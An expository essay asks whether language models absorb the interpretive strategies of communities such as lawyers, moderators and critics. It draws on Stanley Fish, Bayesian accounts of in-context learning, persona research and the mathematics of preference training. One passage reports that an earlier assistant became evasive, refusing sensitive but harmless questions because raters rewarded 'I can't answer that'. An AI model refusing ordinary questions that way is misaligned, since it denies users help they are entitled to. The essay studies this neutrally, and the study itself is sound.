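# Whether language models absorb the interpretive strategies of the communities in their training text

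## Interpretive communities and the ways a model could take over their reading

An interpretive community is a group, such as lawyers or literary critics, whose members learned shared ways of reading through training and practice and so tend to find the same meaning in a text. The American literary theorist Stanley Fish popularized the term with a 1976 essay. He wanted to explain why people with the same schooling so often agree about what a text means, even when its words allow other readings.

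A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on an enormous quantity of writing. Much of that writing is the work of interpretive communities: court judgments, critical essays, the decisions of people who police online forums. A model may take nothing from it but facts and phrases, or it may also take over the habits by which judges, critics and forum moderators get from words to meanings. The difference matters whenever someone gives a model an instruction that admits two readings, because the result then depends on a way of reading that nobody wrote into the instruction. (To say that a model "reads" a text in a certain way means only that its answers treat the text as having that meaning.)

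### Fish's theory

The title of Fish's *Is There A Text In This Class?* (1980) comes from a question that a student asked one of his colleagues on the first day of a semester. In Fish's telling, the colleague thought she was asking about the set book and named the Norton Anthology. But the student had taken a course with Fish and wanted to know, "do we believe in poems and things, or is it just us?" (quoted in Cultural Studies Now's *Summary*, 2017). She was asking whether this teacher thought texts had meanings of their own.

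The colleague first heard a clear question about textbooks, because that is what students ask on the first day. Once he placed the student as a pupil of Fish's, he heard an equally clear question about literary theory. At no point did he hear words with no meaning, or with every possible meaning at once. Language Goes on Holiday's *Is There a Text in This Class?* (2014) quotes the lecture on the more general point that a listener hears an utterance already knowing its purposes, rather than working them out afterwards. Literariness' *Key Theories of Stanley Fish* (2018) attributes the limits on the colleague's understanding to institutional practices and assumptions, not to a fixed meaning in the language itself.

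Fish had made the argument behind the anecdote four years earlier, in *Interpreting the "Variorum"* (1976), which begins with disputes in a scholarly commentary on Milton's poems. One sonnet ends by calling a man "not unwise" if he can judge the pleasures of food, wine and music "and spare to interpose them oft". Critics disagree over whether "spare" means "leave time for" or "refrain from", so the lines either recommend those pleasures or warn against them. One editor of the commentary, A. S. P. Woodhouse, thought the evidence plainly favoured "refrain from". His fellow editor, Douglas Bush, concluded the opposite from much of the same evidence. Fish thought this was what usually happens when critics try to establish a meaning from the words alone, because the evidence will support whatever reading they bring to it.

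Fish argued that critics bring prior decisions to a text. Before he reads Milton's elegy *Lycidas*, he has already decided that it is a pastoral and that Milton wrote it. Those decisions dispose him to look for certain themes, to attach significance to flowers and shepherds, and to mark off parts of the poem as lament or consolation. Someone who had decided that the poem expresses fantasies and psychological defences would look for other things and find them. Fish could also read George Eliot's novel *Adam Bede* with his pastoral habits and find a pastoral there. He called such dispositions interpretive strategies. This report uses the term to mean habitual ways of getting from a text and a situation to a reading.

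Fish used communities to explain why readers agree, and why one reader treats different texts differently, even though strategies shape what they read. The more usual explanation is that texts are stable and make readers respond to them. In Fish's account, readers agree when they belong to the same community, and one person reads in several ways because he belongs to several. He claimed that strategies exist before the act of reading and "determine the shape of what is read", and that they belong to communities, from which individual readers learn them. These learned strategies constrain readings, since nobody makes up a private way of reading from nothing, but the words don't fix a reading because another community could find something else in them.

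Fish's best-known illustration is a class that read a list of names as a poem. In the summer of 1971 he taught two morning courses in the same room in Buffalo, New York. The first was on linguistics and literary criticism. The second was on seventeenth-century English religious poetry, and its students had been learning to identify Christian symbols and infer a poet's intention from them. Fish recounts in *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One* that one day, when the second class came in, the blackboard still showed an assignment for the first, a column of scholars' surnames: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman, the last with a question mark because Fish had forgotten how many n's it had. He drew a frame around the names, wrote "p. 43" at the top, and told the students that this was a religious poem of the kind they had been studying.

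The students began interpreting the names at once. They took Jacobs as a reference to Jacob's ladder, the ascent to heaven. Rosenbaum is German for "rose tree", so they connected it with the Virgin Mary, the rose without thorns. They read Thorne as the crown of thorns, and Levin as both the priestly tribe of Levi and the unleavened bread of the exodus. They had three readings of Ohman, "omen", "Oh Man" and "amen", and had trouble only with Hayes. One student counted letters and reported that the most prominent were S, O and N.

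The students in this class knew they were reading a poem before they found poetic features in it, whereas on the commonsense view readers notice such features first and conclude from them that a text is a poem. Their teachers had taught them that poems are dense and unified and that every part counts, so they searched until they found significance in every part. Fish rejected the reply that the list was "really" an assignment all along, because to see an assignment, a person must already know what a class is and what students do between meetings. Assignments also come with their own habits of reading, which, unlike those for poetry, allow a student to ask which parts to leave out.

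Fish says that he repeated the exercise at nine or ten universities in three countries with the same result, even with people who knew that the list had begun as an assignment. He gives no counts and had no comparison group, so it remains a demonstration. It shows convincingly that a label can lead trained readers to interpret very unpromising material. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that any names would have worked. The substitute names that Fish proposes, from the faculty of Kenyon College, include Temple, Jordan, Star and Church, which already have religious senses. He also sets aside readers' difficulty with the name Hayes without explaining it. A weaker version of the theory, in which strategies determine much of a reading but the words make some readings harder than others, is easier to defend and is enough for the question about language models.

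The theory covers more than poems. When Fish's student William Newlin waved his hand during a lesson, everyone in the room saw a request to speak. In a class of young children, Fish remarks, the same gesture might have been a request to go to the bathroom. Instructions to a language model are more like Newlin's gesture than like *Lycidas*, because they are short and practical, and the sender assumes that the setting makes their meaning clear.

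Readers of Fish often call him a relativist, and he grants part of the charge. In *Stanley Fish*, a magazine interview from about 2016, he told Scott Parker that standards of judgment belong to particular communities and that there is no neutral standard for choosing between them. Within a community, though, members can call a reading right or wrong, and usually they must. (Fish had also argued at length with the legal scholar Owen Fiss over what constrains a judge's reading.) So anyone who scores a model's reading of a disputed rule as correct has to name the people whose reading serves as the standard.

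### Strategy and opinion

In the same interview, Fish said that members of an interpretive community have been educated and initiated into a practice, after which they see their workplace as already organised and meaningful. In a university classroom, for example, neither he nor his students need to ask what the blackboard is for. He was correcting the common misunderstanding that people form an interpretive community just by sharing a point of view or an interest, as *Star Wars* fans do.

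People who share an opinion about what should happen may still use different strategies to interpret a rule. Suppose an apartment building has the rule "No dogs in the building", and a blind tenant moves in with a guide dog. Two members of the residents' committee both want the dog to stay. One reads the rule by its wording and concludes that it forbids the guide dog, because a guide dog is a dog, so the committee must vote to change the rule. The other reads it by its purpose and concludes that it never applied to the guide dog, because the residents adopted it to prevent noise and mess, and a trained guide dog causes neither. A neighbour who dislikes the tenant and wants the dog gone might use the same strategy as the first member and agree that the rule forbids the dog.

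The example depends on the difference between what a rule's words literally cover and what the rule was for. Many disagreements over rules take this form. The example also suggests how an experiment could separate someone's reading of a rule from their opinion about the outcome. "Should the dog stay?" asks for an opinion, while "Does the dog break the rule?" asks for a reading. One answer to the second question is still weak evidence, since people can bend a reading toward the outcome they want. The evidence is stronger if someone finds, across many cases, that guide dogs, ambulances and hated neighbours' bicycles all break rules whose words cover them, whether or not the result is welcome. That pattern would show a habit of reading rules literally rather than a preference for certain outcomes.

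Interpretive strategies cannot always be separated from opinions and values. The strategy that Fish quotes from Augustine's *On Christian Doctrine* has a value built into it, since it holds that everything in Scripture bears on the love of God and of one's fellow creatures. If a passage does not seem to, the reader should take it as figurative and keep interpreting it until it does. Readers can also reach a conclusion before they have evidence for it. Fish's *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable* describes two critics who cite the same word in William Blake's poem "The Tyger" to support opposing readings. One of them, Raine, had already decided that the answer to the poem's closing question was no, and Fish argues that she would otherwise never have thought of the cabbalistic writings she named as Blake's source. An account of reading should therefore include opinions and values when they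 change what someone takes the words to mean.

### How a language model is trained

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows more probable the next time. After a great many adjustments, the model can appropriately continue almost any kind of document, whether a sermon, a contract or an appeal court's judgment.

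A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text and has no settled role in a conversation. If someone types in a question, the model may answer it or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are also a common kind of document.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers give the model demonstrations of good answers, adjust it toward answers that received high ratings, or train it to follow written principles. Many of the demonstrations and ratings come from annotators, people paid to label or rate text, usually under written guidelines. An annotator choosing between two answers has to interpret both the user's request and the guidelines.

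A model could thus pick up a community's ways of reading from documents its members wrote, or from the judgments of people who rated answers. Fish's account gives some reason to expect that documents could carry them. He compares definitions of poetry to recipes, because a definition that calls poetic language complex directs readers to look for complexity. Critics write such recipes down, and they also publish many of their readings. But Fish also insists that members of a community seldom reflect on most of what they know. If nobody in a classroom has to ask why the seats face one way, few people will write the reason down. Pretraining text therefore contains many finished readings but only occasional recipes, and the model takes no part in the classroom itself. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can learn a community's ways of reading from finished readings alone.

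Scholars had connected Fish's idea with statistical models before today's assistants existed. In a 2017 blog post, Ted Underwood, who studies literary history with quantitative methods, recommended models that learn from human judgments, such as which books a particular group of readers selected. He granted that this method is circular, as he thinks all interpretation of history is, but argued that it can do more than reproduce categories people have already drawn. For instance, a researcher can train a separate model on each community's responses and test whether the models agree. In his method, the researcher decides whose responses go into which model, whereas pretraining combines the writing of many communities in one model, mostly without recording which community an interpretation came from. This leaves open which interpretive strategies the resulting model will use.

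### Four hypotheses

The single-community hypothesis is that a model reads as one community does, whatever the context. Fish takes a human example from Augustine and says that a community with one rule for all texts will produce the same text forever. A model of this kind would bring the same habits to a statute and to a house rule, and would give a judge and a tenant the same reading.

According to the blend hypothesis, a model reads with a fixed average of several communities' strategies. Fish describes nothing equivalent, since his readers may move between communities but do not average their strategies. A reader halfway between lawyers and laypeople might seem odd to both groups, but training a single model on everybody's writing could still produce such a reader.

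Under the repertoire hypothesis, a model has several communities' strategies available, and the context selects among them. The word "repertoire" comes from Fish, who wrote in 1976 that a community which believes in a variety of texts will have a repertoire of strategies for making them. In a follow-up piece that year, he described his teaching as adding to other people's repertoire. He also argued that an author's marks on the page work as directions only for readers who already have the strategies. By the same reasoning, telling a model to read as a lawyer would help only if training had already given it something of how lawyers read.

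The no-stable-strategy hypothesis is that a model's readings vary too much with irrelevant details to count as any strategy. These details might include the order in which a question lists the possible answers, or a synonym that no human reader would care about. Fish's opponents feared this kind of anarchy among human readers. He replied that it would arise only if people made their texts completely at random, which their membership in communities prevents. A model has no such membership, so his reply does not rule out anarchy in models.

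A hypothetical example with numbers makes the predictions easier to compare. In each of 100 cases, a rule's wording covers someone's conduct, but the conduct doesn't harm the rule's purpose. Community A, which tends to read rules by their wording, finds a violation in 80 of the cases, while community B, which tends to read them by their purpose, finds one in 30. A researcher gives a model the cases in a setting that belongs to A, then in one that belongs to B, and then repeats both rounds with trivial changes in phrasing.

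| Hypothesis | Violations found in A's setting | Violations found in B's setting | Effect of trivial rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-community (here, A) | about 80 | about 80 | small |
| Blend (equal weights) | about 55 | about 55 | small |
| Repertoire | about 80 | about 30 | small |
| No stable strategy | unpredictable | unpredictable | as large as the effect of changing the setting |

The cases must be ones on which the communities differ, because where A and B agree, a match with A doesn't show whose reading the model follows. Totals can also mislead, since a steady 55 might come from a blend of the two or from agreement with a third community that the researcher didn't measure. To tell these apart, the researcher has to compare the specific cases the model counts as violations with those each community does.

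A test that gives the model no setting can't distinguish a repertoire from a blend. A model with a full repertoire might produce 55 there too, because nothing in the question indicates whose reading the asker wants. Only a change of setting separates the two, and Fish's blackboard is a good example of how to make one. He told his students what kind of text they had before them and left the method of reading to them. If a researcher instead instructs a model to "apply the literal wording, as lawyers do", and it complies, the result shows that it can follow a stated method, but not that it had learned how lawyers read. It would be better evidence if a model, told only that the text is a statute, agreed with lawyers case by case, including the cases where lawyers depart from the popular picture of them.

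The answer may differ between stages of training. A base model might learn many interpretive strategies, and post-training might then narrow them to the habits of the annotators or of the people who wrote their guidelines. If a finished assistant reads everything in one way, that is therefore weak evidence about what it learned in pretraining.

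## How pretraining text can carry ways of reading

Some documents contain a text, a case, and someone's reading of how the text applies to the case. In a court judgment, a judge quotes a statute, describes what someone did, and explains whether the statute covers it. On a web forum, a moderator removes a post and names the rule it broke, and other members argue that it didn't break any. Legal commentators revisit decided cases and complain that a court read the wording too broadly.

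Pretraining turns each of them into a prediction task. Suppose a town bans fires on its beach, and a judge has to decide whether a man broke the ban by lighting a gas stove there to make tea. The model has the judgment up to the words "I find that the stove was", and it must assign probabilities to "a fire" and "not a fire". The wording of the ban and the facts help, and so do the earlier pages, which show how this judge interprets rules. "A fire" becomes more likely if she has spent those pages on dictionary definitions, and "not a fire" if she has spent them on the hot embers that used to burn children's feet.

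A model predicts verdicts better if it can tell which community wrote them. Suppose the two communities in the earlier example, which find violations in 80% and 30% of cases, each wrote half of the decisions. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. A model that can't tell the communities apart does best by always predicting a violation with probability 0.55, and its penalty averages 0.99 bits per verdict. A model that can tell them apart predicts 0.8 or 0.3, and its penalty averages 0.80 bits. Training therefore pushes the model toward any internal features that separate the two communities, without anyone having to label the documents.

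Writing contains signs of who produced it. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a classifier told Reddit communities apart by language alone with 74.1% accuracy, though much of that may come from subject matter. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which is closer to the roles that matter here, sorts explanations of who wrote a text by the evidence they use. Its categories include the format of a peer review, wording from a standard review form, and the inference that the author is a researcher acting as a reviewer.

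A guess about the writer stays useful because writers are consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and says that persona and situation together predict what someone does. An interpretive strategy fits this description, since a literal-minded judge keeps reading literally from case to case, while the verdict changes with the facts. The paper treats the claim that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas as a hypothesis. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) go further in *The Persona Selection Model*, writing that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the people in it, including their goals and dispositions. "Requires" seems too strong, because a model could save a good part of those 0.19 bits by learning only that judgments full of dictionary definitions tend to end one way. That shortcut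 might not carry over to a new kind of case.

### The origins of the idea

Marks and colleagues claim no originality for their account. One of the earlier writers they credit is Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. He added that this representation then affects what the model generates. ("Infers" means only that the model's internal state carries the information.)

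Andreas's first demonstration used an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each, without labeling the authors, and trained a small neural network to continue them. He could recover the type of author from the network's internal state partway through a document with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for A-type documents, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, but the network had learned that each document had one author and continued it coherently.

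For evidence from real text, Andreas drew on other people's experiments. Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and found a single unit that indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and colleagues had asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, compared with 58% when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who answers carefully and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these last two prompts contained information about the test questions, so the context changed how the models answered in general. This resembles Fish's experiment with the blackboard, but the helpful prompt also described the professor's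 wish to be truthful, which comes close to telling the model how to answer. Andreas himself called the evidence narrow slices, all from English.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already supplied the mathematics. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its internal numbers. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", for instance, GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues proposed that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a biography, and that a model must infer it to continue the document well. When someone supplies a prompt, the model makes the same inference and averages its predictions over the concepts that might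 be in play:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proves a theorem about inferring a concept from the examples in a prompt, for text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a word at each step. Here, each concept sets the probabilities of the moves. The weight of a rival concept relative to the right one is proportional to exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log of the ratio of an example's probability under the rival to its probability under the right concept. If r is negative, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added. For example, if each example is half as probable under the rival, ten examples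 cut its relative weight by a factor of about a thousand.

However, a prompt is unlike an ordinary document because it joins unrelated examples, and the joins are improbable under every concept. The theorem therefore requires the words within each example to give more evidence for the right concept than the joins can give against it. It also assumes that the model has fitted the pretraining data exactly and that the data included the concept behind the prompt.

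Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents, about 10 million words or symbols, which they generated from five concepts. Networks trained on it became more accurate as prompts contained more and longer examples. In-context learning disappeared when the training data contained only one concept, and also when it contained every possible transition between words but in random order. It also failed on prompts from concepts absent from the training data. In-context learning therefore required documents that each followed one of several consistent patterns, not just a variety of words. The order of the examples also mattered, and rearranging the same four could change accuracy by 10 to 40%.

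### The mixture formula

Putting interpretive communities in the place of concepts gives a formula for readings:

p(reading | context) = Σ_c p(c | context) × p(reading | context, c)

The sum runs over communities c. The first factor is the weight the context gives to each community, and the second is the probability that a member of that community would give the reading. The substitution is an extrapolation, since Xie and colleagues worked with patterns of artificial words and Andreas with authors' beliefs and attitudes. But *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula for human conversation, with a speaker's unstated emotions, beliefs and goals in place of c.

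In these terms, a single-community model gives one community all the weight in every context. A blend divides the weight among communities in the same proportions in every context, while a repertoire changes those proportions with the context.

Suppose a forum has the rule "No personal attacks", and someone posts that another member's argument is lazy. The following numbers are invented. The context so far gives weight 0.70 to lay readers, 0.20 to moderators and 0.10 to lawyers. Lay readers find a violation with probability 0.6. Moderators do so with probability 0.9, perhaps because they have seen what such remarks lead to. Lawyers do so with probability only 0.2, since the post attacks an argument and the rule protects persons. The model's probability of finding a violation is then

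0.70 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The person asking now adds a cue, the phrase "within the meaning of Rule 3", which sounds legal but doesn't indicate an answer. Suppose such a phrase appears in 1% of lay discussions of this kind, 5% of moderators' and 60% of lawyers'. By Bayes' rule, each community's new weight is its old weight times the probability of the cue in that community, divided by the sum of these products (0.077).

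| Community | Old weight | Probability of the cue | Product | New weight | Probability of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Moderators | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Lawyers | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.78 | 0.2 |

With the new weights, the probability of a violation falls to about 0.33. A model with a fixed blend would keep it at 0.62, because the phrase adds nothing to the rule or the facts.

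There is a second way to separate a repertoire from a blend, and it needs no cue at all. Ask about two similar posts in one conversation, and suppose that whichever community governs the first answer also governs the second. The probability of two violations is then

0.70 × 0.6² + 0.20 × 0.9² + 0.10 × 0.2² = 0.418.

If each answer came independently from the blend, the probability of two findings of violation would be 0.62², or 0.384. In a repertoire, the first answer is evidence about who is reading, so the probability that the next answer is a finding of violation rises to 0.67 after a finding of violation and falls to 0.53 after a finding of no violation.

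The difference is small. In 1,000 conversations a researcher would expect 418 double violations instead of 384, and chance alone moves such a count by about 15 in either direction. A tendency to repeat the previous verdict could also explain the excess. A better second question would divide the communities differently. Take the rule "No links to shops" and a member who links to a shop's safety recall. Lay readers might find a violation with probability 0.3, moderators with 0.2 and lawyers, who follow the wording, with 0.9. If the model has a repertoire, "no violation" for the lazy argument should now make "violation" more likely for the recall notice (about 0.42, against 0.29 after the opposite answer), whereas mere repetition would make it less likely.

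### Later tests

The evidence since 2022 supports the general idea better than the exact arithmetic. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked small models, mainly one with eight billion parameters, whether a given statement was something they would say. They preceded each question with up to 128 others, answered as a person of a certain character, such as a narcissist, would answer them. As the number of examples grew, the models' answers changed slowly, then abruptly, and finally levelled off. Bayesian updating predicts this S-shaped curve, because evidence adds up in the log odds. The equation the researchers fitted predicted the models' probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five sets of questions.

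The fit is impressive, but the equation includes a departure from strict Bayesian updating. If the examples are independent, each should on average add the same amount of evidence, but in these models later examples added less than earlier ones. A page of legal phrases would therefore shift a model's reading less than strict Bayesian updating implies.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used a different test and concluded that it is not. Falck and colleagues gave six models, the most capable of which was GPT-4, 50 results from a biased coin and asked each to predict the next one. They then had each model make up more results and predict again. The made-up results contain no new information, so a Bayesian learner's prediction should stay the same on average. Most of the models passed with 25 made-up results, but they failed more often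 with 100, and nearly all failed when the data came from a bell curve instead of a coin. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a small task with sentences about symptoms and diseases.

The two results are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues measured how far examples move a model's answers, while Falck and colleagues checked whether a model's successive predictions are consistent with one another. A model might shift toward lawyers' readings after a legal phrase and still track poorly how far it has shifted. The direction of the fall from 0.62 to 0.33 is therefore credible, but the exact figures are not. The failure on longer runs also matters for the test with two posts, because a model's own answers could shift its later ones for no good reason.

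Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on producing what people say next in a conversation. On three collections of real conversations, the larger base models' output matched the human text closely, scoring between 0.95 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the two are statistically indistinguishable. The post-trained versions scored well below that, which fits with later training narrowing a model's range. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, appear within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. They remained largely effective for steering the model after post-training. None of the four traits studied was a way of reading.

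It is less clear how well a context can select among these characters. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analysed 145,090 posts and comments that five models wrote under 43 personas. From the words alone, a classifier could identify the model with 92% accuracy but the persona with only 32.6%. Random guessing would identify the persona about 2% of the time, so the persona instructions had an effect, but the models' own habits showed far more strongly in the text. The study did not test whether interpretation follows the same pattern as vocabulary. If it does, a legal context would make a model read more like a lawyer but leave much of its usual way of reading in place.

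*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different doubt about the mixture formula, which combines whole communities and so cannot represent a model that learns a community's habits piecemeal. Its experiments trained models further on stories about human characters with odd habits, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger, and the assistant then showed those habits. No coherent type of person in the pretraining data talks about crows on cue, so the models can hardly have been selecting a ready-made persona. They seem to have picked up a loose pattern and applied it to the assistant, a character who resembled those in the stories. A model might likewise pick up only some of a lawyer's habits, reading lists as a court would and exceptions as a layperson would.

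### What written text leaves out

However well a model infers who is writing, it can learn only from readings that someone wrote down. Much of a community's practice is never written down, including the unspoken knowledge in Fish's classroom and the unstated criteria that moderators apply. Kang and colleagues observe that text contains no direct record of what its authors did, although people often talk about what they have done and what they intend to do. They consider accounts of past actions more reliable than statements of intention. Similarly, forum moderators explain in published guidelines how they intend to read the rules, but their actual readings appear in removal logs, which are usually harder to find.

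Training text also lacks the cases that nobody explained. Most applications of a rule cause no dispute, so nobody writes about them, while published judgments concern matters that somebody thought worth contesting. A model may therefore learn more about how lawyers argue over borderline cases than about how they sort ordinary ones. Forums lose deleted posts, so a later copy of a forum contains mainly the posts that survived. Even when a judge gives reasons, they are the reasons she chose to publish. Andreas makes the general point that training text gives a model no direct evidence of the writers' internal states.

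Some communities, such as congregations and trades that teach their rules by word of mouth, write very little, so a model may have seen few or none of their documents. If lawyers in the worked example had started with a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.10, with lay readers making up the difference, the same legal phrase would have raised the lawyers' weight only to about 0.03. A community that starts with no weight stays at zero whatever the cue, which corresponds to the failure that Xie and colleagues saw with unfamiliar concepts. Kang and colleagues leave open which groups pretraining over- or under-represents.

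The groups a model learns to distinguish may also not be the ones a sociologist would name. Andreas warns that a system that must discover hidden variables without labels often settles on the wrong ones, and he suggests that even a small number of documents with information about their authors might help. The category a model associates with legal phrases could easily include television lawyers and forum members who quote rules to each other. A model that followed this mixed group would sound like a lawyer but disagree with actual lawyers about how to read a text.

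Lay readers present the opposite difficulty, because their readings depend partly on what they don't know. A tenant takes "quiet enjoyment" in a lease to be about noise, while a lawyer knows it is a promise that the landlord will not interfere with the tenancy. According to Kang and colleagues, both base models and assistants struggle to "unknow" things when they imitate someone less informed. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do. A base model could correctly infer that a tenant is writing and still give "quiet enjoyment" its legal meaning.

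## How post-training favours some readings over others

A base model can continue a document as a judge, a moderator or a tenant would have written it. An assistant has to give one user one answer, and post-training makes some answers more likely than others. For example, the manager of an apartment building might give an assistant the house rules and the doorman's log, and ask for a notice listing this month's breaches. One rule is "No dogs in the building", and the log records a visitor with a guide dog. The assistant must decide whether to list the visit, but the manager hasn't said whether to read the rule by its wording or its purpose.

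Somebody's way of reading can enter post-training through the demonstrations, the ratings or the written principles.

### Demonstrations written under guidelines

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the basic procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, many of which came from customers, and trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. In the guide dog case, a contractor would write a notice that follows one reading and probably wouldn't mention the other. Training on that notice makes the model more likely to follow the same reading when it gets similar prompts.

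The researchers asked contractors to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The researchers acknowledged that a contractor who sees only the prompt may interpret it differently from the person who wrote it. When that happened, the contractor's reading became the training target. Skipping unclear prompts removed many of the most ambiguous ones, so the model saw few demonstrations of how to handle them.

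When the guidelines settle a question, training rewards the reading of whoever wrote them. If the guidelines require contractors to apply house rules by their purpose, a contractor who would otherwise have listed the guide dog leaves it out. Contractors follow their own habits on questions the guidelines don't cover.

The OpenAI researchers also trained the contractors at the start and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so a reply to one contractor could shape how all of them judged answers. This resembles, on a small scale, how an interpretive community initiates its members. But there is little evidence that the group developed a distinctive way of reading. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time when comparing answers, while a separate group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

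### Ratings of rival answers

Raters judge finished answers instead of writing them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. They then adjusted the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Raters can reward only the readings that appear in the answers they are shown, so if every draft of the notice lists the guide dog, they cannot favour leaving it out.

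Raters also have to interpret their own instructions. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) discusses an earlier assistant that gave evasive replies to sensitive questions. The researchers had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses. "I can't answer that" harms nobody, so the workers probably often chose it, and training made the assistant evasive. The paper says the evasiveness may also have come from asking workers to pick the more harmful response at each step of some conversations. If the main explanation is right, training rewarded a literal reading of the instruction that the researchers had not foreseen, when they wanted an assistant that was useful as well as harmless. In later tests, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were harmless.

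### How a majority can become near-unanimity

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the notice that leaves the guide dog out (reading A) and 40% prefer the notice that lists it (reading B). In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers the first:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The developers then train the assistant to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best solution is already known, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).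 For two answers this gives

trained odds of A = starting odds of A × exp(0.405/β).

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58. If A and B each started at 50% probability, A rises to about 98%.

The multiplier equals 1.5 to the power 1/β, where 1.5 is the raters' odds of 60 to 40. A model that starts with even odds therefore reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1, and any smaller β exaggerates the majority. The table gives the trained probability of A for β = 0.1.

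| Raters who prefer A | Model starts with A at 50% | Model starts with A at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 98% | 86% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

When raters split evenly between two answers, both get the same reward, and the model keeps its starting odds between them. GX-Chen and colleagues note that lowering β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, doesn't make the rarer answer more likely in that case. So the reading habits learned from pretraining and demonstrations change least on questions where raters are most evenly split.

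The calculation applies to each kind of prompt separately. If most raters want house rules read by purpose and insurance policies by wording, training pushes the model toward almost always reading each that way. The model could still keep a repertoire of strategies for different settings, although the minority's reading would nearly vanish within each one. A blend would be harder to preserve, because the model would give both readings in steady proportions only where raters were almost evenly divided.

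The derivation pools all the raters, so a reward model receives the same evidence whether each of 40 raters chooses A 60% of the time or 24 always choose A and 16 always choose B. If those 16 are the lawyers in the group, their reading almost disappears from the assistant even though they applied it every time. A 60–40 split is also more contested than the average comparison in OpenAI's data. Two raters drawn from such a split agree 52% of the time, while the 72.6% agreement in that data corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16 if every comparison is equally divisive.

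It also assumes that the two notices differ only in their reading. One may be shorter or more polite, and a rater may choose it for that reason. A rater might prefer a third draft, which asks the manager about guide dogs, to either of them. Most of the prompts an assistant will receive have no rated responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate from other cases.

Reward models start out as language models, so their scores reflect more than the ratings they are trained on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama models with others built on Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, one developer's reward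 model scored "Freedom" highest when built on Llama and "Love" highest when built on Gemma, although the preference data were the same. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect, in which reward models slightly favour text from their own base model's family, whatever their training data.

Neither finding is about how rules are read, but reading habits could affect the reward in the same way. In the example, an inherited lean of 0.405 toward B would cancel the effect of the 60% majority.

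The value of β is illustrative, and its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Developers do use smaller values. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on mathematics training, treats 0.04 as a large coefficient. It reports that this value delayed a collapse in training but lowered accuracy by keeping the model too close to its starting point. With the rewards in the guide dog example, β = 0.04 would multiply the odds by about 25,000.

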